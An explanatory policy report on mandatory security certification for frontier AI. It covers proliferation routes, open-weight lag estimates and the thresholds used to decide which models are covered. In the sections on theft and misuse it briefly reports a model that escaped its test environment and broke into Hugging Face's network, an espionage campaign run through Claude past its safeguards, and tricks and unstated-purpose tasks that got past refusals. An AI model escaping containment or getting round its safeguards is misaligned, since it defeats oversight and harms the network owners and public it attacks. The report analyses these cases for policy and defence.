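# Mandatory Security Certification for AI and Other Dual-Use Technologies

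## What security certification is and what proliferation means

Security certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or facility meets a defined security standard. Under a mandatory pre-market scheme, a company may not sell or release a product until it is certified. Researchers, AI companies and some governments have proposed such a scheme for the most capable AI systems. They worry that a system able to help a chemist find a medicine, or an engineer find the weak points in a bank's software, can give much the same help to a poisoner or a thief. They hope that an independent examination before release would slow proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here means the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals.

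Certification is an old instrument, and most of its working parts have nothing to do with AI.

### The six steps of a scheme

Suppose a country wants every motorcycle helmet on sale to protect its wearer against a blow of a given force.

1. A committee writes the standard. It fixes how much of the blow the shell must absorb, how firmly the strap must hold, and how a laboratory should measure both.
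2. An accreditation body examines the test laboratories and officially recognises those that are competent and independent. These become the scheme's assessors.
3. The maker sends samples to an assessor, whose staff drop them on an anvil and compare the readings with the limits in the standard.
4. If the samples pass, a certification body issues a certificate. It has a scope: it covers the design that the laboratory tested, and no other helmet from the same factory.
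5. The government forbids shops to sell helmets that lack a certificate.
6. The certification body goes on checking, for instance by buying helmets off the shelf, and suspends or withdraws the certificate if they fail.

A weak step makes the other steps less effective. If the committee sets the impact test too low, even a careful laboratory will pass poor helmets. If shops may sell uncertified helmets, a maker whose helmets fail the test can still sell them, though without the certification sticker.

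### Declarations, audits, certificates and licences

The usual names for these activities come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by ISO and IEC, two organisations that publish international technical standards. The vocabulary uses "certification" only for a statement by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product. A maker's statement that its own product conforms is called a declaration, even if the maker hires an outside consultant, as long as the maker controls the consultant.

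In practice people blur the distinction between certification and declaration. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that large developers "certify" every year that they have complied with their own safety frameworks. ISO/IEC would call this a declaration, though it would carry civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Anthropic proposes independent evaluators in a separate provision.

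ISO/IEC also define "third party" more strictly than most writers on AI do. They list regulators among the bodies that represent users, so an agency that tested a model on the public's behalf would be a second party, and its approval would have no special name. Proposals for AI tend to ignore this distinction, because their aim is to have someone other than the developer evaluate the model. Anthropic, for example, would be content for a government agency to eventually take over the evaluators' work.

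In an audit, an auditor from inside or outside the company gathers information and judges it against requirements set beforehand. A certificate is one possible result, but an audit may also end in a private list of faults that customers never see.

A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A certificate records a finding and, as ISO/IEC note, carries no legal guarantee by itself. It gains legal force when a government refuses a licence or market access to anyone without a certificate.

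Many certificates never gain that force. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the former international association of accreditation bodies, mentions the programme for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for how an organisation manages the security of its information. Companies commonly seek this certificate because customers ask for it. It covers the organisation's management, so a company may hold one even if no outsider has examined its products. Such a voluntary scheme rewards firms that already take care. It leaves a gap as a barrier to proliferation, because the developer with the most dangerous product and the weakest precautions has the least reason to apply.

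### Two meanings of "security"

In proposals for AI, "security" refers both to protecting the model from theft and tampering and to protecting the public from what the model can help its users do.

Anthropic's framework contains both. To protect the model, developers would run a security programme covering the whole environment in which they build it, including the computers that train and run it, the access they give to outside partners, and their own staff, any of whom might steal it. They would regularly have people attack their defences to find weaknesses. They would also watch for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities.

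Developers would test whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, a loss of human control over AI systems, or automated research that speeds up any of these. They would then have to show what risk remains with their safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that stop users from getting dangerous help.

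The two jobs call for different examiners. Someone who can judge whether a data centre would withstand a foreign intelligence service may not know whether a chatbot's answer would help a novice to culture a virus. A developer can also do one job well and the other badly. It may keep its servers close to impregnable but sell the public a model that explains dangerous procedures to anyone who asks. Or its model may refuse all such requests but be so poorly protected that somebody steals it and trains the refusals away. Anthropic says that a model fit for release is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". A buyer or minister who sees only the words "security certificate" cannot tell which job the assessor examined.

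### Weights, frontier models and dual use

The thief would want the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn a user's input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, which is more than an ordinary customer of a closed model can do. The customer sends requests to the company's computers, where the company can filter and record them and close the customer's account. A developer gives up those controls when it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

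A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Writers differ over whether the definition should include danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, applies the term to particularly capable general-purpose AI, whether or not it is dangerous. The choice matters for certification because a model that leads the field this year may be ordinary in two years, but could still give a weapon-maker any help it can give now.

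Dual-use technology has both civilian uses and uses in weapons or attacks. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. That system was a narrow chemistry tool, but general-purpose models now raise the same problem in software. They can find vulnerabilities, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser.

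This limits what an assessor can establish. Anderljung and colleagues point out that how harmful a model's action is may depend almost entirely on circumstances its developer cannot see, such as who is asking and why. A standard that accepted only models incapable of harm would exclude many useful ones. An assessor has to judge how harmful the worst plausible use would be and how well the safeguards would prevent it.

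### Why software spreads differently from uranium

Much of the effort to prevent nuclear proliferation depends on uranium being a physical material. A country that gives uranium to another has less left for itself. Someone has to mine the uranium, and enriching it for a weapon takes a specialised plant. Inspectors can weigh what a plant holds and check whether any is missing.

Weights are computer files, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the owner with the original. An inspector therefore cannot detect copying by looking for a missing quantity. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights to researchers who applied. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

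Nobody can recall such copies. Hosting sites can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere or keep one at home. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open release as one-directional. A company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. It also loses the ability to observe how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source.

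Cost adds to the problem. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating an advanced model in the tens of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the figure for leading models in the hundreds of millions. Running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse one than to build one.

The contrast with uranium has limits, however. A copy of a very large model is of little use without people who know how to run it and powerful chips, which are physical objects that a government can count. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of frontier open-weight models is mainly a danger from well-resourced actors. But a capability can spread even if nobody copies the model. In November 2020, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two years later, another group had built and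 published OpenFold, which was similarly capable and needed much less training data. The group did not steal DeepMind's weights, so securing them would not have prevented this.

All this weakens withdrawal, the last step in the helmet scheme. When a certified helmet turns out to be faulty, withdrawal stops the factory from selling more, and the old ones wear out. Withdrawal can also work for a closed model, because the company can switch it off. If an open-weight model is withdrawn, law-abiding firms might stop offering it, but every downloaded copy would keep working. That is the main reason to examine such a model before release. However, a certificate issued just before sale comes too late for a model that someone stole during development.

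### From the first proposals to 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation* made an early case for dealing with both dangers. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily agree with every claim. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards can fail once a model is in use, and that capabilities proliferate quickly. They concluded that governments would need agreed safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply.

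Anderljung and colleagues compared three levels of strictness in enforcing compliance. They thought voluntary certification was useful for building expertise but probably insufficient. At the second level, a supervisory authority could fine offenders or bar them from the market, mostly after they had broken the rules. The third, licensing, would require approval in advance. A licence for wide deployment would resemble the approval that a drug company needs before it sells a medicine. A licence for development could require protection against theft. They compared this second kind of licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States, even for test flights.

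They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, which did not yet appear to them to have such severe abilities. They thought licences would be warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They also admitted that good tests for dangerous capabilities were lacking, that hasty rules could make poor methods hard to replace, and that regulators without expertise might fall under the industry's influence.

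The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of its AI accountability report. NTIA thought a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers and encourage developers to compete on trustworthiness. It judged a mandate for all AI systems impractical because AI was likely to end up in products and processes of every sort. That is a strong objection to a universal mandate, but it has little force against a scheme limited to a handful of frontier models, which several organisations had asked NTIA to consider. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted pre-release certification of powerful systems to cover information security, safety culture and technical safety. OpenAI supported licences for future generations of the most capable models. The startup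 group Engine replied that mandatory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies, and NTIA accepted that any benefit had to be weighed against the value of easy market entry.

In mid-2026 the heads of three leading laboratories backed the idea within about five weeks of one another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release, although they disagreed about whether a federal agency, an industry-funded body or an international forum should run it. When Amodei called in June for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) observed that his company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios also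 raised the complaint about moats, noting that the three companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

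## How dangerous AI spreads, and which routes a certificate can close

Whether certification would slow proliferation depends on how people would otherwise get dangerous capabilities. Someone may steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers, misuse it as an ordinary customer, download published weights, or build an equally capable model independently.

### Theft

Theft is the route with the least public evidence. Anthropic calls weights high-value targets, including for sophisticated state actors, but its proposal gives no example of a theft. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its model's weights, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic would therefore require developers to tell a government agency within 15 days of discovering that a covered model's weights were stolen. Any figure for the yearly chance of theft is a guess until such reports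 accumulate.

Certification can make it harder to steal a model's weights if the assessor examines the developer's defences as well as the finished product. It cannot rule theft out, because some employees need access to the weights and a foreign intelligence service can keep trying.

The assessment also gives thieves another target. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models, and some outsiders might work with versions whose safeguards the developer had reduced or removed. Anthropic wants these outsiders to protect their access as strictly as its sensitivity requires. Careless assessors could increase the risk of theft, which certification is meant to reduce.

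A check at the point of sale can miss dangers that arise during testing. In July 2026, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American consultancy, an AI model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. No customer had misused the model, nor had anyone stolen it. A certificate for the developer's test facilities might have helped, but a certificate for a product on sale would not have.

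### Distillation

The evidence on distillation is more specific, though it comes mostly from the companies that complain of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. The policy journal Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs.

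Fortune (2026) noted that the line between such copying and normal industry practice is blurred. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, which laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to copying without permission.

This copying seems hard to stop because the accounts average about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer might also reach. A developer has to recognise that thousands of unremarkable accounts are working together. A certificate could require it to look for such patterns and check who its customers are, and Anthropic wants channels through which developers would warn one another. These measures would make copying slower and more expensive, but they would not end it while the model remained on sale, because the copyist needs only the answers that every customer receives.

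It is also unclear how much dangerous ability passes to the copy. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 test vulnerabilities, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. If that is right, safeguards that withhold dangerous answers from a developer's customers also withhold them from copyists.

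However, distillation may not be the main reason Chinese models are so capable. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article about a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, concludes that the simplest explanation for the model's strong results is that the company, whose GLM series goes back to 2021, is very good at its work. Account checks in California do not slow down a competitor that relies on its own skill.

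### Misuse through ordinary access

Booz Allen recounts that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. The attackers used Claude, and they needed only access to the product and a way past its safeguards, not stolen weights or a copy of the model.

Certification has most to offer here, because an assessor can ask a model for dangerous help in many different ways and withhold the certificate until the developer fixes the safeguards. The result depends heavily on which requests the assessor tries. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks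 without stating a malicious purpose. An assessor who tried only the openly malicious requests would have thought the safeguards fairly good.

In the same tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. This suggests that a demanding standard could strengthen the safeguards of the weaker products.

Even excellent safeguards protect the public only while the attacker has to use the developer's service. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Agents are programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. If an attacker runs both the agent and the model on private computers, no company can cut off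 access by closing the attacker's account.

### Published weights and rival developers

If a law requires developers to get a certificate before publishing a model's weights, the authority can prevent publication by refusing one. Publication is the route that certification most clearly closes. But the law is harder to enforce against foreign developers, and Chinese companies released most of the leading open-weight models of 2026.

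Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates both points. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before it released the weights. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as good at attacking three of them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Cutting the data may have weakened Kimi somewhat, but anyone could download a model that was still capable of hacking. An independent test could have revealed this before Moonshot released the weights. A British or American certification requirement would not have bound Moonshot, but either government could test foreign models before letting its own companies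 offer them.

Current US arrangements leave much the same gap at home. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. The framework therefore covers only models that their developers can still switch off, and not open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

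Rival developers can also reach a dangerous capability independently. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed exceptionally large advances in hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted that the two scored about the same on a range of cyber benchmarks. To keep the capability off the market, a certification authority would have had to refuse both models. An American scheme could at least have covered both companies.

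The number of foreign competitors is also growing. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it saw more Chinese companies reaching the frontier of open-weight models. A certificate has no effect on a developer that neither needs the certifying country's market nor operates under its law. Governments try to slow such developers by restricting their access to advanced chips, but smuggling weakens these restrictions.

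| Route | Effect of certification on a covered developer | How the capability can still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Delays it, by requiring stronger defences | Insiders, persistent states, thefts from uncovered developers |
| Distillation | Delays it, by requiring monitoring and account checks | Copyists spread their requests over many accounts |
| Misuse through ordinary access | Prevents some of it and delays the rest | Attackers disguise their purpose or switch to an open-weight model |
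| Publication of weights | Prevents it, if the authority can refuse | A developer in another country publishes a similar model |
| Independent development | Does not touch it, unless development itself needs a licence | Rivals reach the capability by their own work |

### How much time a certificate can buy

Certification can only delay the spread of capabilities that foreign developers will eventually publish. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

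*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was only 64 days behind when its weights were released.

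Comparing individual models can be misleading, so Epoch AI averaged the gap between open and closed models over every day from January to May 2026 and got four months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead could plausibly be statistical noise. When it required the open model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. CAISI encountered the first problem when it tested GLM-5.2. Z.ai rated the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. In another evaluation, CAISI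 put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

For security certification, the gap between open-weight and frontier models in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ones, and the best measurements concern hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate in October. AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested the gap had broadly held while both open-weight and frontier models improved.

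The improvement was quick. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average, and a month later Kimi K3 reached step 17. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

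Suppose, then, that an American authority refuses to certify a closed model because it is too good at hacking, and that nobody steals it. If foreign developers keep up their pace and publish their models, attackers will be able to use an open model with similar capability roughly half a year later. The refusal will have delayed attackers by about that long, and continuing to refuse after that will do less to keep the capability from them.

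A review that only postpones release may achieve less. Suppose the open-weight lag is five months and certification takes two. If foreign developers rely on their own research, their open model arrives on the same day as it would have without the review, three months after the closed model goes on sale instead of five. If they depend on distilling the closed model, they cannot start until it goes on sale, so their version is also two months late. Nobody has measured how much they rely on each method well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

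AISI regards the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. That works only if the repairs reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

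Biological threats are even harder to deal with. AISI warns that its results cover only hacking, so its figure of four to seven months may not apply to help with pathogens. Even if it did, a half-year delay could be long enough to repair a browser, but a country could do little in that time to prepare for a new disease. Anthropic points out that disease surveillance and emergency stockpiles take years to build.

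The delay is longer for attackers who can't afford the chips that the largest open-weight models need. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the frontier. Attackers who rent computing power don't have to wait for these smaller models. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

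### The dispute over publishing weights

To gain time, a government could ban its own developers from publishing dangerous weights and press other countries to do the same. Whether it should is the most contested question in this field, partly because both sides make many valid points.

The case against publishing a model's weights is that it cannot be undone and that users can remove the model's safeguards. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused only occasionally and complied when they asked again. An assessor would therefore have to judge an open-weight model by what it could do without safeguards, and many useful models might fail.

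AISI also accepts that open weights have benefits. People can run a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. As a compromise, developers could give the weights only to approved researchers, but Meta's LLaMA leaked under such an arrangement.

Supporters of open models also stress competition. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at well below their prices. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of the lobbying, but it does not show that the danger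 is imaginary, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) defends open-source AI on grounds of ownership as well as price. It describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone. These are good arguments against a ban on open weights in general, but they have little force against a certificate for frontier models only, because neither project needs a model that can break into a company's network. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

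The argument from defence bears more directly on proliferation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in, which The Next Web attributes to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argued that systems able to stop one attack could fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an emergency and most hospitals do not.

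Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested this claim. GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level of ability, and more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of serious new harm. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks then followed, which people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) nervously stood by most of his argument, but conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry works with software.

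In the reconsideration, Lambert usefully distinguishes a vulnerability from a successful attack. To exploit the flaw that GLM-5.3 found in Firefox, for instance, an attacker still had to get people to visit a prepared website. The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence, since some came from people looking for flaws to fix, and Lambert does not trace the hacks to open-weight models. The record so far counts against predictions of immediate collapse, but it does not show that publishing even stronger models would be safe, and it concerns only software, which people can repair.

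According to Axios, Z.ai first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, and published the weights later. A certification scheme could require such a delay so that defenders get the model first. The length of the delay and the willingness of developers in other countries to observe it would matter more than the principle.

### The weakest developer

Copies of a model are permanent, so one failure can undo every other developer's precautions. A calculation with entirely invented figures shows how this affects theft.

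Suppose that each of *n* developers has a yearly chance *p* of losing a model to thieves, and that the losses are independent, meaning that a loss at one developer makes a loss at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one developer gets through the year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one loss is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five developers each have a 10% chance of a loss in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year is 41%. If certification halves the risk for all five, the chance falls to 23%. This is a large improvement, but it is still a delay, because the chance of at least one loss over five years is 72%, compared with 93% without certification.

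Now suppose that the scheme covers only four of the five developers. Their risk falls to 5% each, but the fifth developer's risk rises from 10% to 30%, perhaps because thieves turn to it when they find the others well defended. The chance of at least one loss is then 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.70), or 43%, which is higher than at the start. If the fifth developer's risk had stayed at 10%, the chance would have been 27%. On these figures, partial certification is worse than none once the fifth developer's risk passes about 27.5%.

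Real losses would probably not be independent, because several developers may use the same flawed software or attract the same thief. Their losses would then tend to fall in the same year. If each developer's risk stays the same, this makes a year with at least one loss less likely, but a year with several losses more likely. The formula also counts all losses equally, though a thief gains less from a model that an open-weight rival will match in four months than from one its developer has not yet released.

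Even if certification made theft from the four covered developers impossible, the uncovered fifth would keep the total risk at 30%. Certifying all five, with a 5% risk remaining at each, would lower the total to 23%.

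## Which models and developers would need a certificate

Almost any real scheme would leave out some developers, like the fifth one in that calculation, because a government that required a certificate for every AI model would have to examine thousands of harmless ones. It could decide which models to cover by the computation used in training, the size of the company, what the model can do in tests, or what the model is for. The laws now in force require documents and risk assessments rather than certificates, but a certification scheme could borrow their definitions.

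### Training computation

Most existing rules are based on the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A total of 10²⁶ operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, ten times as many as 10²⁵.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act explains that the law presumes a model to be among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is less capable than the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

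California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations combined with a test of company size.

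*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can estimate the count of operations before they build a model. They would therefore know in advance whether they needed a certificate. The report adds that the companies running the data centres may be able to confirm the count, but it advises against using the count alone.

Confirming the count is still difficult. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check a developer's reported figure or confirm that it has disclosed every training run. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that probably passed 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, and mentions 22 more that might have. When a developer had published too little information, Epoch sometimes inferred the computation from test scores. On models with known figures, this method was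 wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

The amount of training computation is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold counts this computation.

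*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that compute thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This seems too strong for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably passed it, though smaller versions such as o3-mini probably did not.

Distillation is another way to stay below the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. It is far from certain that a developer could do as well when distilling a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but if so, the copy would need only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

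### How a computation threshold ages

Training methods and data improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability. Suppose the amount falls threefold a year, which is roughly what *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated from the prices of open models. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ after *t* years, where 3^*t* = 10. This gives:

*t* = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

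After that, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model and stay below both the Californian and the European lines.

Most recent estimates are faster. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and guessed that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ takes one year at tenfold, 3.3 years at twofold and about seven months at fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. It estimated a 16-fold or 60-fold fall each year, depending on how the results were combined, so the same drop would take about ten months or seven.

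All these figures are rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

There may also be no steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes in how developers design and train language models, both of which help more when the developer uses more computation. If that is right, part of the yearly improvement came from developers using more computation, and a developer working below the threshold would gain less than the averages suggest. According to Ho, the results imply a 2.23-fold improvement a year, so the drop would take almost three years. However, the experiments used small models, and the results had to be extrapolated by a factor of about 100,000 to apply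 to real ones.

As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, even though cheaper training also lets dangerous models stay below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

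An authority therefore has reason to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, and to lower it to keep dangerous models in scope. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee, would let an official raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. That suits a law meant to follow the leading companies, but not one meant to slow proliferation, because an ability does not become safer when more people can afford it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to lower the threshold as dangerous models became cheaper to train, and that counting computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train them.

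### Company size

Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that meet the computation test and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue from any source.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into two tiers by how much they have earned and how much they have spent on AI development over three years. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to hire an auditor to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Only very large developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act is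 Congress's best*).

Anthropic's proposal would cover a laboratory that meets either the revenue or the spending threshold, so it would include one that spent $20 billion on research before it sold anything. The FRONTIER Act would put the same laboratory in neither tier, because it requires both revenue and spending. But the Act and SB 53 both count a company together with its affiliates, so a large company could not avoid coverage by training its models in a small subsidiary.

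*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a test based on company size may cover large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. Adding a computation test mostly solves this. The more serious weakness is that a size test would miss small companies that build dangerous models.

### Measured capability

The remaining American proposals would select models by their capabilities. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that a standards body choose benchmarks and treat any model that scores high enough as "Frontier-class". The rule could apply to open and closed models from any country. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, requires agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would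 use the tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Anthropic thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

This approach comes closest to measuring the danger. It would require a certificate for a cheap model that could break into a company's network, but not for an expensive one with no dangerous abilities. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a certificate, and by then the developer has already paid to train it. Under SB 53, officials reviewing the law's definitions should favour ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Classified tests meet neither criterion well, although the White House's plan would let developers ask the government about a model while they are still building it.

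Which models need a certificate also depends on the choice of tests. The White House's tests cover only hacking, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

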